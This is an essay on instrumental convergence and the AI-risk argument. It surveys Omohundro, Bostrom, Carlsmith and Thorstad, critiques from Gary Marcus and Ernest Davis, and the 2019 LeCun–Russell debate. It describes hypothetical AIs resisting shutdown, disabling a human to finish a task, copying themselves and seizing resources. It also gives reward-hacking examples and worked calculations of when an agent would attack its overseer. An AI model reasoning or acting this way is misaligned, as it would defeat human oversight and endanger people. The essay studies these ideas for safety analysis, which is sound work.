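# Should the case for AI risk rest on convergent instrumental goals? The argument and its treatment by Gary Marcus and other critics

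## How the argument from convergent instrumental goals works

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims would find many of the same means useful. A chess program and a program that searches for new drugs, for example, could both do more of their work if they kept running, had more computing power and met no interference. Since at least 2008, writers on AI safety have used this idea to argue that very capable AI systems would tend to seek power, even if their designers had given them harmless tasks, and that people could lose control of the world to them. These writers speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

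Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, places the idea of convergent instrumental goals at the centre of recent worries about AI catastrophe. Some researchers have tried to prove it as a theorem, while Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but not that power is one of them. Both alarmed and sceptical people often argue about AI in public without mentioning the idea. Whether the case for AI risk needs it depends on which version is meant, because people use the same name for claims of very different strength.

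### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. Suppose a woman in Chicago wants to see her sister in New York. She books a flight, checks when it leaves and gets up early to pack, but she would drop all of this if her sister turned up at the door. Seeing her sister is the final goal, and the rest is instrumental.

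Passengers on a flight to New York may be going to a job interview, a funeral or a football match. A stranger could not guess these reasons, but could guess that anyone with a reason to be in New York will want a ticket and the money to pay for it. Money is a convergent instrumental goal because it helps with so many of the things people want. We can therefore guess fairly safely that a person will want money, even if we know almost nothing about their other goals.

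Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a stranger example of the same inference. A traveller lands on a distant planet and finds giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. She can guess that somebody built them for a purpose, even though she can't tell whether the builders made cars or computers, because many kinds of manufacturing involve moving materials efficiently from one place to another.

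### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this kind of reasoning to AI. By "drives" he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His reasons are easiest to follow in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk. He assumed only a system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system was built. From this he derived the following drives.

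- Self-improvement: a system that makes its own algorithms more efficient will do better at its task for the rest of its existence, so a single change can pay off enormously.
- Rationality: inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off. According to the expected utility theorem of economics, an agent escapes such losses only if it behaves as though it gave every outcome a numerical value, its utility, and chose the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.
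- Goal preservation: if someone reprogrammed a book-loving agent to burn books, the agent would from then on work against everything it now values. By its present lights, that is a reason to prevent the change.
- Accurate measurement of success: a chess robot may keep a count of its wins. If its goal is to win games, a false count does nothing for it, and it has reason to protect the counter from tampering. (If its goal were a high number on the counter, it could raise the number and stop playing.)
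- Self-protection: a chess robot that someone has switched off plays no more chess.
- Resources, and their efficient use: more space, time, matter and energy allow more of almost anything, and a goal that concerns only chess gives no weight to the people who had the resources before.

Omohundro concluded that without very careful design, even a chess robot would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal. He did allow exceptions. For instance, an agent in a conflict might serve its original goals by changing them to include a real desire for revenge and letting its opponents see that desire, because the threat would deter them.

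Four years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the idea and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. He disliked the word "drive", which suggests a psychological pull. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, yet people with all sorts of aims do it because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of those aims.

Bostrom makes two claims. The first is that attaining any of several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is in most cases and in many different circumstances. The second, which he infers from the first, is that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His list overlaps with Omohundro's, but he attaches more conditions to it.

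An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life. Bostrom thinks preserving final goals matters even more than survival for software that can copy itself or move to another machine, because if one copy is lost, the others can go on pursuing the same end. Better reasoning helps an agent choose better plans, although an agent with reliable expert advice might not bother to improve its own. Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same inputs.

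Bostrom argues that even an AI with no rivals to impress could want more than a modest amount of resources. With mature technology, it could use matter and energy for almost any project, and self-replicating space probes would make further supplies very easy to obtain. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use the surplus to build defences around that region and computers to plan how to use it. He adds that the situation is different when technology requires many resources or when other agents of similar power are competing for the same things.

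Later writers usually group the items on these lists under the term "power". An agent that survives and has money, knowledge and skill can bring about more of the outcomes it might want. Power-seeking in this sense means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and it need not involve a desire to rule others.

### The standard argument

None of this yet amounts to a prediction of disaster. The standard argument adds several other premises:

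1. People will build very capable AI systems that pursue goals, by making plans and carrying them out.
2. The final goals of these systems may differ from what people want, however intelligent the systems are.
3. Most such goals make power useful, so the systems will tend to seek it.
4. Power that an AI takes is power that people lose, and a sufficiently capable AI could take nearly all of it.
5. Therefore a disaster is likely unless someone prevents it.

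The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives the most detailed version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He sets a deadline of 2070 and assigns each step a probability. His premises include strong incentives to build such systems, and power-seeking that causes more than a trillion dollars of damage and then grows until nearly everyone is disempowered. He multiplied the probabilities to get a chance of about 5 per cent, which he raised to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

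The usual reason to expect goal-directed systems is that they are useful. A company that wants an AI to run a business or a laboratory wants something that can plan and follow through. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's survey of the arguments, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), adds reasons why developers might release a dangerous system. Competition leaves less time for safety work, some people will not take the danger seriously, and a system may appear safe during development and behave differently once in use.

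The premise about goals draws on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who minds pain in the ordinary way but is wholly indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. His preferences may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, could have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal.

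Orthogonality is a claim about which goals are possible, not which goals developers will produce. The argument therefore also needs a reason to expect misalignment, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. One reason is that developers may reward the wrong thing. Bales and colleagues describe a system whose designers rewarded it for points in a boat-racing game. It learned to steer in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A system may also learn a goal that suits only the conditions it was trained in. Another program learned to collect shields in a game with monsters and kept collecting them when there were no monsters. Tarsney adds that developers would have to be confident they had removed such tendencies before a system first had the chance to act on them.

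If all of this is right and an AI ends up with a goal that nobody intended, orthogonality makes that goal hard to predict, but it need not be hostile. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, for example, has no hostility to people built into its goal. The convergence premise adds a reason for conflict that does not depend on what the goal is about. The machine could calculate more digits with more hardware, and people might switch it off. Bostrom concludes that such an agent would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if it could, to eliminate threats to itself. It might cooperate with people while doing so produced more digits and turn on them when it no longer did.

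Carlsmith makes the same point with an AI that runs an electricity grid for two towns and, because its objectives are flawed, supplies only one of them during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the future of humanity is not at stake. The case would be different if the system hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers who came to take it off the grid. Carlsmith likens ordinary accidents to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup as an adversary such as a power-seeking AI would. He therefore ties misalignment to existential risk through convergence. He argues that when a capable planner pursues flawed objectives, we should expect by default that in some circumstances it will also seek power its designers did not intend it to have.

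Bales and colleagues mention two ways an AI could get that much power. It might have superior ability, or many systems might cooperate to do what one could not, since software is easy to copy. Once AI systems compete with people for influence and materials, they may try to limit human interference or take over resources people depend on.

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gave the argument its standard illustration, the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a multi-author encyclopaedia-style entry, describes how it would go from collecting and buying paperclips to raising its own intelligence and using up the resources that people need to live. A modest target might not prevent this. Bostrom notes that an AI told to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check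 and recheck the count if it had nothing better to do. The example shows that a trivial goal can lead to catastrophe without any malice, provided that the agent is powerful enough and cares about nothing else. Both conditions are premises of the example, so it is not evidence that anyone will build such an agent or that developers' methods would produce one.

### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

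The word "tend" in the premise about power could mean two very different things. The weak thesis is that power, resources and survival would help with most final goals. The strong thesis is that advanced AI agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. Bales and colleagues define instrumental convergence in the weak sense, as a claim about what is useful. But the standard argument ends in human disempowerment, which requires AI agents to seek power and get it.

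The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds a third claim between these two, that many intelligent agents would pursue such things to some degree. His example is money. He works for a salary, yet he would not rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The weak claim is that money is useful to him, and he acts on it by working, but neither fact implies that he would take money no matter how much it harmed others.

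In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith set out the conditions that would have to hold for an AI to try to seize power, and said he had left the idea of convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. The AI's plans must govern its behaviour, and it must stick to them long enough to carry them out. It must also recognise seizing power as an option. Finally, it must care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An AI that must finish a coding task in ten minutes, for example, may have no time to hack into extra computers, however much they would help.

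Even then, seizing power has to look better to the AI than everything else it could do. Carlsmith's illustration is an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She puts her chance of success at one half. If she succeeds she gets about ten million dollars, but she must lie and steal to get it and then live abroad under a false name. If she fails she may go to prison. Her alternative is to keep a job that she may quite like. In symbols, theft is the better choice for her only if

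p × S + (1 − p) × F > N

where p is the probability of success, S the value she places on success (counting what she has to do on the way), F the value of failure and N the value of carrying on as before. The weak thesis bears on only one part of this sum. It gives a reason to think that power would be worth something to the AI once it had it, which raises S. It leaves open how much the AI dislikes the steps on the way, how bad failure would be for it, and how well it could do by cooperating. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, had made a related point about AIs that might defeat humanity but could not count on it: worse odds make an attack less likely to work, and they also weaken the motive for attacking at all.

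The sum becomes much simpler if the AI is so far ahead of everyone that it could take over easily and in many different ways. Then p is close to 1, so the consequences of failure hardly matter, and if the AI objects to one route it can choose another. The only remaining question is whether it would prefer to have the world. Carlsmith observes that a very weak form of convergence is enough for that. He thinks earlier writers had this situation in mind, which helps explain how they could move so quickly from "power is useful" to "the AI will take over". Without such an advantage, the strong thesis needs separate support for each part of the sum, as well as reasons to think that the attempt would succeed and that people could not undo the result afterwards.

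Some routes to catastrophe don't depend on convergent goals. People may deliberately misuse AI to do great harm, or they may give unreliable systems access to weapons, power grids or other things where a mistake can kill many people. They may also gradually hand over decisions to AI systems because the systems are useful, until they have little influence over their own affairs.

### Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, has argued on both sides of this debate. He is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University and a persistent critic of the neural-network methods behind today's leading AI systems. He also founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. Since the early 2010s he has written for general readers about the dangers of AI, and has discussed the chess-robot and paperclip examples from the convergence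 literature. He has also debated people who take the thesis much more seriously than he does.

Marcus's record is a useful test because he has doubted that machines will seek power and still campaigned for strict regulation of AI. Many who share that doubt think talk of AI catastrophe is overblown, while many who fear catastrophe assume that machines will seek power. He has also taken these positions publicly for more than a decade, as the technology changed a great deal, so readers can trace what he thought of the thesis at each stage and which dangers he thought remained without it.

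## Marcus on chess robots, paperclips and the game of Go, 2012 to 2019

Marcus's October 2013 New Yorker essay, *Why We Should Think About the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (available in full from the Oxford Martin School), discusses James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a book for general readers that takes its core argument from Omohundro. Marcus credits Omohundro with the argument that a smart enough chess robot might want to build a spaceship to get resources for its other goals. Barrat added that a purely rational machine might protect itself by attacking future threats, which Marcus took to include people unwilling to hand over their resources.

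Marcus thought Barrat's argument was flawed because it presumed that any sufficiently complex system with a goal will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. Machines that play chess well, such as IBM's Deep Blue, "haven't shown the slightest interest in acquiring resources". But he also warned against complacency, because "the goals of machines could change as they get smarter". Once computers can reprogram and improve themselves, Marcus wrote, the risk that they will outwit people in battles for resources "cannot simply be dismissed". He thought machines would probably be smarter than people at just about everything before the end of the century, and that the real question was how to instil values in them.

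So Marcus did sometimes discuss the thesis. In 2013 he credited it to the right person, doubted its most general form and still took the danger seriously. He had come close to the subject a year earlier in "Moral Machines", a New Yorker essay mainly about self-driving cars and robot soldiers, where he said that machines would need ethical systems within two or three decades. A forum post, *“Moral Machines” article in the New Yorker links to SI paper*, pointed out that he had linked to work from the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Unknown Unknowns*, Marcus (2013) argued that people take unclear, distant risks less seriously than they should.

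His reason for concern differed slightly from Omohundro's. Marcus imagined that a smarter machine might develop different goals, whereas the machine that Omohundro and Bostrom describe keeps and protects its original goal but sees more ways to achieve it. If a chess program learned what money and electricity were, it could find uses for them without changing its goal. If machines would seek resources only after acquiring a new goal, decades of chess programs without that goal would be reassuring. But if they need only to see and use a wider range of means, Deep Blue is weak evidence of safety, because it could only choose chess moves.

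### Three arguments against the paperclip machine

Marcus sounded more dismissive in a Big Think video from around the time of *Rebooting AI*, the book he published in 2019 with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In the video Marcus retells Bostrom's paperclip example with a machine that runs out of metal and goes after people for the little they have in their bodies. He calls such stories "science fiction fantasies" and gives three reasons:

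- Machines are nowhere near resourceful enough to do this.
- A machine that could chase people down for their metal would need a lot of common sense, and with common sense and a basic law against harming humans it would not do it.
- No machine could play Go in 1970, and now machines beat the best humans, but their desire to take territory on the actual planet has not grown at all.

He doesn't mention self-improvement, which had been his reason for caution in 2013.

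The point about resourcefulness was fair when he made it. He said that machines then could not make paperclips "unless you carefully show them every detail of the process". He had been making similar points for years. Marcus (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet*, granted that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had a point about the threat to humanity, but thought it was many decades away. According to Electronic Design's *Maybe it is time to fear the robots* (2014), he wrote that computers could land airplanes but lacked a teenager's ability to learn a new video game. In a 2019 podcast, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 25*, he said he had asked the language model GPT-2 how much water is left after a bottle breaks and all the water comes out, and one of its answers was two hundred gallons. He guessed that human-level AI was between 20 and 100 years away.

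Much of this is now out of date. On the podcast Marcus described understanding as the ability to read a children's story and work out who did what to whom, and why. Language models in 2026 can do that and answer questions like the one about the bottle. They can also write software and finish long tasks without anyone showing them each step.

Marcus's complaints about reliability have held up better. He said a system that works most of the time may be good enough to recommend books, but a driverless car that had an accident one time in ten would be a disaster. That distinction matters today because language models still make mistakes that are hard to predict. He also joked that anyone attacked by robots could lock the door or climb a tree, but neither would help against software that acts over the internet.

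Machines no longer have to be shown every detail, so that is no longer a reason to dismiss the paperclip machine. The objection was only ever about timing, as Marcus half admits when he calls the scenario "a long way away, if ever". Its failure does not show that a capable machine would seek power. A more resourceful AI can find more routes to power, but whether it would take one still depends on its goals and its other options.

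### Territory on the board

The Go argument is more durable because it doesn't depend on machines being weak. Marcus grants that machines have superhuman skill at Go and observes that they have not become ambitious.

But a Go program can only place a stone or pass on each turn, and in training it is rewarded for winning. Marcus himself explained on the podcast that DeepMind's AlphaGo knows little beyond a grid of one size. It has no idea that there is a board with stones on it, or that the game is a metaphor for battles over land, and he said it would need another 30 million games to learn to play on a slightly smaller board. More computing power might well help such a program win, so the weak thesis could be true of it. But the program doesn't know that computers exist, and no move in the game would get it more computing power, so it fails Carlsmith's condition that an AI must recognise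 seizing power as an option.

An observation supports one view over another only if it is more likely on one than on the other. Let E be the fact that Go programs became superhuman and never tried to take land. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, says that

odds after E = odds before E × P(E | thesis true) / P(E | thesis false)

People who accept the convergence thesis for agents that can act in the wider world expect E just as strongly as people who reject the thesis, because a Go program cannot act there. The fraction is therefore about 1, and E should not change anyone's mind about such agents.

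The example does refute the broader claim, which Marcus reports as Barrat's, that these drives may be inherent in all goal-driven systems above a certain level of intelligence. If Deep Blue and AlphaGo count as goal-driven systems, and skill at their games counts as intelligence, the claim is false. Its defenders then have to limit it to systems that can act outside their task and know enough about the world to recognize what resources are for. This is a significant concession, because it means a program can be far better than people at something difficult without giving cause for this kind of worry.

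Some of the people Marcus was arguing against already drew this distinction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine (2020) that AI that beats people at Go is still limited. He was concerned about giving goals to autonomous robots that roam freely, because nobody can write down every exception and caveat a goal should include. A better test than Go would give a program a task, access to a real computer network and something to gain by going beyond its instructions.

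### Common sense and a rule against harm

The common-sense argument has two versions. In the first, understanding is enough, because a machine that knew as much about the world as a person does would see that turning people into paperclips is absurd. In the second, understanding lets developers give the machine a rule. If they told it not to harm people, it would know what they meant.

Popular accounts of the danger encourage the first version. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on the website of CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, describes Bostrom as worried about a powerful agent that "lacks common sense". But under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more common sense would not be enough to solve the problem, because the thesis allows for a machine that knows how much people value their lives and gives this no weight.

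Davis had already defended the idea of a rule in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which he thanked Marcus for his feedback. He described Bostrom's example of a machine that gathers the galaxy's resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and didn't deny that the resources would help it. He objected to other parts of the argument, above all the idea that giving a computer an ethical point of view is especially hard.

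Davis thought understanding ordinary human ethics was one of the easier problems in AI. Bostrom feared that a superintelligence would be a master manipulator, but Davis argued that a manipulator needs to know what people consider moral, because one who seems completely amoral will do badly. And if an AI can understand morality, he asked, why should it be technically difficult to get the AI to follow it? He suggested choosing admirable people who are dead, so that the AI cannot manipulate their preferences. The AI would know their biographies and be told, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." He meant this only as a minimum standard that would stop an AI from killing or enslaving everyone. He would feel safer with a superintelligence that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out a higher morality and might decide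 that humanity should be eliminated.

Rob Bensinger replied in February 2015 in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He mainly argued that an AI could understand human morality without coming to share it, just as we can understand a stranger's motives without adopting them. Davis's own example of a con man fits this point, because a con man has to know what his victims think is decent but doesn't have to be decent himself.

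Bensinger also asked when developers would install the rule. Suppose they want an AI to do what Gandhi would want. If they write the rule before the AI is intelligent, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code, and may get the definitions wrong. If they wait until the AI understands the words, they rely on a powerful machine to interpret the rule honestly, so they need other safeguards first. The result is also hard to check. We can see whether a program has solved a visual puzzle, but people disagree about ethics, and a system that gets ethics wrong may be just as powerful as one that gets it right.

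Davis has turned out to be right on one point, that an AI would come to understand moral terms as it gained other abilities. Developers today don't have to define these terms in code. They train a language model on an enormous amount of human writing, from which it learns what people mean by "harm", and then train it further to behave as they want. Bensinger's distinction still matters for the further training, because a model could behave well in training for several different reasons, some of which might not lead it to behave well when it has more freedom.

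Davis restated his position in an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*. He said that an AI with common sense would realise that there is "no point in turning the world into paperclips". But that depends on the AI's goals, and there is a point if its only goal is to make paperclips. He argued more convincingly that designers don't need to solve ethics, only to build a machine that understands it well enough not to do "spectacularly foolish and evil things".

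Davis said that he and Marcus had made the common-sense argument at length in *Rebooting AI*, which has a chapter called "Trust". In a short notice of the book, McLaughlin (2019) reports their view that programmers could build machines that understand time, space and causality, and that such machines could then understand a general instruction such as not to injure a human being. The publisher, Penguin Random House, says in its description that we won't need to worry about "machine overlords" if we are wise along the way. On The Jim Rutt Show, Marcus summarized the book's advice on killer robots as not to worry about them any time soon, since robots had never shown any interest in human affairs.

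None of this contradicts the weak thesis. Money and computers could still be useful to a machine with a firm rule against harm, just as Thorstad's salary is useful to him though he doesn't want to rob a bank. The rule works against the strong thesis, because it makes harmful steps towards power unattractive to the machine, but only if developers manage to instil it. Marcus accepts this in the video, where he says people will be OK once machines have common sense and "some basic values" and there is a little legislation. This is a hopeful view of how hard alignment will be. Most of the people he is criticising would agree that an AI which really had those values would be much safer.

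He also assumes that we will give machines values in time, since he doesn't expect them to become resourceful enough even to contemplate the paperclip scenario "until we have all that stuff built in". So far events have not followed that order very closely. AI systems have become far more resourceful since 2019, and the methods for giving them values are still imperfect. Marcus had also reviewed Barrat's book, which argued that Asimov's laws of robotics could not manage the danger, but he later appealed to Asimov without answering that argument.

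### Could people stop it?

Davis also thought that people could keep control of an AI even if it turned out badly. In his review he accepts that a robot might have some tendency to preserve itself, and proposes putting a device inside it, out of its reach, that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal. The robot might still have a reason to avoid shutdown, but it could not act on it. This might work for a robot with one body, but it would do little against Bostrom's self-copying software, because a grenade in one machine does not affect a copy in another. By 2019 Davis also recognised that an AI running the power grid could be too disruptive to turn off, and that malicious people could deliberately build machines without a working switch.

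He also doubted that greater intelligence would bring overwhelming power. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse. If a genius from 2019 arrived in a Neolithic village, he told AI Impacts, the villagers could still kill him. In MIRI's reply, Bensinger emphasised speed, arguing that scientists who thought a million times faster than people could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour, although he admitted they might have to wait for someone to build a particle accelerator. Bensinger also thought a person sent back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted could come to dominate the world.

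Davis's time-travelling genius has only what is in his head, while Bensinger's time traveller can bring anything. An AI's chances would similarly depend on what people had connected it to and how many copies were running. In Carlsmith's calculation, a lower probability of success makes an attempt at takeover less attractive. Davis could be right about that probability even if the weak thesis is true.

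Neither Marcus nor Davis concluded that AI was safe, and the dangers they described would remain if the convergence thesis were false. Marcus said in his 2014 essay that people were already giving automated systems a great deal of power. In the video he says that the power someone has matters more than how bright they are, and that it is probably foolish to let "a glorified calculator" decide who should go to jail or get a job. Shortform's summary of *Rebooting AI* describes the same fear, that people will give power to unreliable systems which then make idiotic and dangerous mistakes. Davis mentioned that cheap robots able to reproduce themselves could spread like the rabbits in Australia without being intelligent at all.

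Davis put the chance that autonomous AI would be one of our major problems in the next two hundred years at less than one in a hundred. He thought serious harm from people misusing AI was much more likely. When his interviewer, Robert Long, asked what would change his mind, Davis mentioned startling progress in machine understanding, which would shorten his timeline and make the safety problem harder. He also mentioned evidence that some kinds of AI inherently turn towards malevolence or "their own purposes", which he thought wildly unlikely but not unimaginable. There has been startling progress since then, and researchers can now test whether AI systems develop purposes of their own on systems that do much more than play Go.

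## The 2019 debate between Russell, LeCun, Bengio and Zador

In September 2019, a month after Davis spoke to AI Impacts, several leading researchers argued explicitly about the convergence thesis in the comments under a Facebook post by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. LeCun had linked to an article he wrote with Anthony Zador, a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Stuart Russell attacked their reasoning. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, tried to establish what the others disagreed about. A forum post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019), preserves the exchange.

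### The argument from evolution

In *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), LeCun and Zador argued that an AI would not want to take over the world. They thought people expect a takeover because they "conflate intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance". Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them gain rank and have offspring. Natural selection also gave even the simplest organisms an instinct to survive. AI systems did not evolve this way, so LeCun and Zador saw no reason for them to have that instinct.

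LeCun and Zador used examples of other intelligent animals to argue that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance.

Zador and LeCun did see dangers in AI: they expected people to turn it into weapons, and they worried about lost jobs and growing inequality. At worst, they wrote, armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, but under human command.

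LeCun and Zador's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks ambition comes with intelligence. It even relies on something close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since they say that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set. But the convergence thesis does not require a survival instinct. Omohundro's chess robot protects itself because it can't play chess when it is off. LeCun and Zador gave a reason to doubt that AI would have survival as a final goal, but did not discuss survival as an instrumental one.

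A reader named Elliot Olds pointed this out under LeCun's post. He wrote that the people who worry about AI think power and survival help with almost any ultimate goal. For example, an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because a shutdown would reduce how much it could make. Olds said he had never seen LeCun address this.

### Russell's coffee robot

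Russell entered the debate by describing a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that collects rewards as its choices move it between states. His agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance that a human will switch it off first, but it can press a button that switches off the human. Russell said the agent would press the button however small that chance was, even though it had "no built-in survival instinct, nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee".

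He gave no numbers, but it is easy to add some. Let the coffee be worth 1 and everything else 0, and let the chance of being switched off be 0.01. The agent can then compare its two options:

- Leaving the human alone is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.
- Disabling the human is worth 1, because the coffee is then certain.

An agent that maximises its expected reward will disable the human to gain even 0.01, because the model contains nothing to weigh against that gain.

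Now suppose that the designers subtract a penalty, c, for harming the human. Disabling the human is then worth 1 − c, and the agent does it only if

1 − c > 0.99, which means c < 0.01

So a penalty of 0.02 is enough to keep the human safe. Russell can use this result to argue that an agent with a harmless goal will attack a person if its designers leave human safety out of its objective, while his opponents can reply that giving human safety a very small weight is enough to prevent the attack.

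Bengio asked LeCun what he made of this. LeCun recognised it as the "instrumental convergence" argument and gave five reasons not to worry:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
- Only "unbelievably stupid" designers would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- Competent designers would also include a way to add new terms to the objective later, as education and laws do for people.
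- Even a superintelligent machine has a physical body and physical needs, so people can attack it. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
- A second machine designed only to stop the first would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

LeCun then complained that Russell had called him stupid in Vanity Fair for supposedly not understanding the argument. He said he understood it, but thought it mattered only in "a fantasy world" where people could design superintelligent machines yet would give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

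LeCun is right that the robot loses its reason to stay on after delivering the coffee, but this depends on the job coming to an end. Suppose the robot has to fetch one cup every morning for 100 days, and each morning there is a 0.01 chance that the human will switch it off for good before it does so. If it leaves the human alone, it can expect to deliver

0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 62.8 cups

If the robot disables the human on the first morning, it delivers all 100 cups. To deter this, the penalty must be worth more than about 37 cups, whereas a hundredth of a cup was enough for a single errand. Designers who chose a penalty with a comfortable margin for the errand would have a dangerous robot if someone later gave it the longer job.

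The claim about specialised machines fitted chess programs, but it is much less plausible now that general language models do many jobs that used to need specialised software.

Zador questioned whether disabling the human was the best plan. Unless the robot was omnipotent, other people might retaliate, or might already have built "protector robots" to stop machines from killing anyone. If, for example, attacking the human creates a 5 per cent chance that somebody will stop the robot before it gets the coffee, the attack is worth only 0.95, and the robot does better by leaving the human alone, even without a penalty. Carlsmith's employee, who is thinking of stealing from her company, faces the same kind of calculation.

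Zador added that an omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to stay on, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem, and compared this to denying that 2 + 2 is 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He also said that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. The numbers support Russell, because a force field harms nobody and so does not incur the penalty c. The robot gets 1 for using one and 0.99 for leaving the switch alone. The designers would need another penalty for shielding the switch, and more penalties for any other ways of staying on that they could think of.

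Zador later accepted that disabling the human was "a solution", but compared it to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which works but is not a natural or likely choice. By then the argument was about whether anyone would build such a robot, and nobody was disputing Russell's calculation.

### Would anyone leave out the brakes?

LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. He granted that this is true but asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He said simple terms in the objective would easily prevent the behaviour Russell feared. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, agreed that it would be odd to build a machine able to kill without teaching it that coffee is not worth a life, but she called value alignment a research challenge. Richard Mallah replied that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and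 that businesses have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

To the question of why anyone would build machines with the wrong values, Russell replied, "That's what we are doing, all the time." Standard AI methods assume a fixed objective that the designers know, and he gave the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun responded that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He presented this as the ordinary correction of a mistake. Russell thought it proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, though he conceded that Facebook had fortunately been able to reset it.

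The Facebook case counts against LeCun's claim that only very stupid people would get an important objective wrong. It also shows that a company can notice such a mistake and fix it. But Facebook's ranking software could not stop engineers from changing its objective. The convergence thesis concerns agents that might have the means to resist such changes and, as Omohundro argued, a reason to do so. Facebook's success is therefore little evidence that correction would work on such agents.

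LeCun also claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. He said that nobody set up fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but that the companies had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and campaigned successfully to keep burning carbon. Even someone who doubts that climate change threatens human survival can accept the general point that an organisation pursuing profit may protect its ability to keep doing so, even when this does great harm to everyone else.

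A month later, another forum post, *Fetch The Coffee!* (2019), made a better case for LeCun than he had. It compares two robots. One is a simple machine programmed to carry coffee and do almost nothing else. The other understands English and can respond to requests nobody trained it for. To fetch coffee, it has to work out whose coffee is meant, how much to bring, and that it should not freeze the coffee to avoid spills or travel via Timbuktu. If it gets this right from a general understanding of what people want, it would be strange for it to conclude that killing someone on the way was fine. Russell's example seems alarming partly because we imagine the second robot, while the mathematics describes something more like the first.

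This improves on Davis's common-sense argument because it gives a reason to expect that the training that makes a machine useful will also make it somewhat safe. But a reader objected in the comments that such a robot's real goal might be something like satisfying requests, and it might then create beings whose requests were very easy to satisfy. The example is far-fetched, but a robot could interpret each request sensibly and still have a final goal that nobody intended. Today's language models resemble the second robot far more than the first. They usually understand what a request leaves unsaid, so the question is how reliably they act on it when doing so makes a task harder.

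### Bengio's summary

Bengio thought the disagreement was about whether people could handle misalignment. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of success and Russell would not. If failure meant extinction, a 0.1 per cent chance of it would mean an expected loss of nearly eight million lives, so people could agree on the probability and still disagree about how worried to be.

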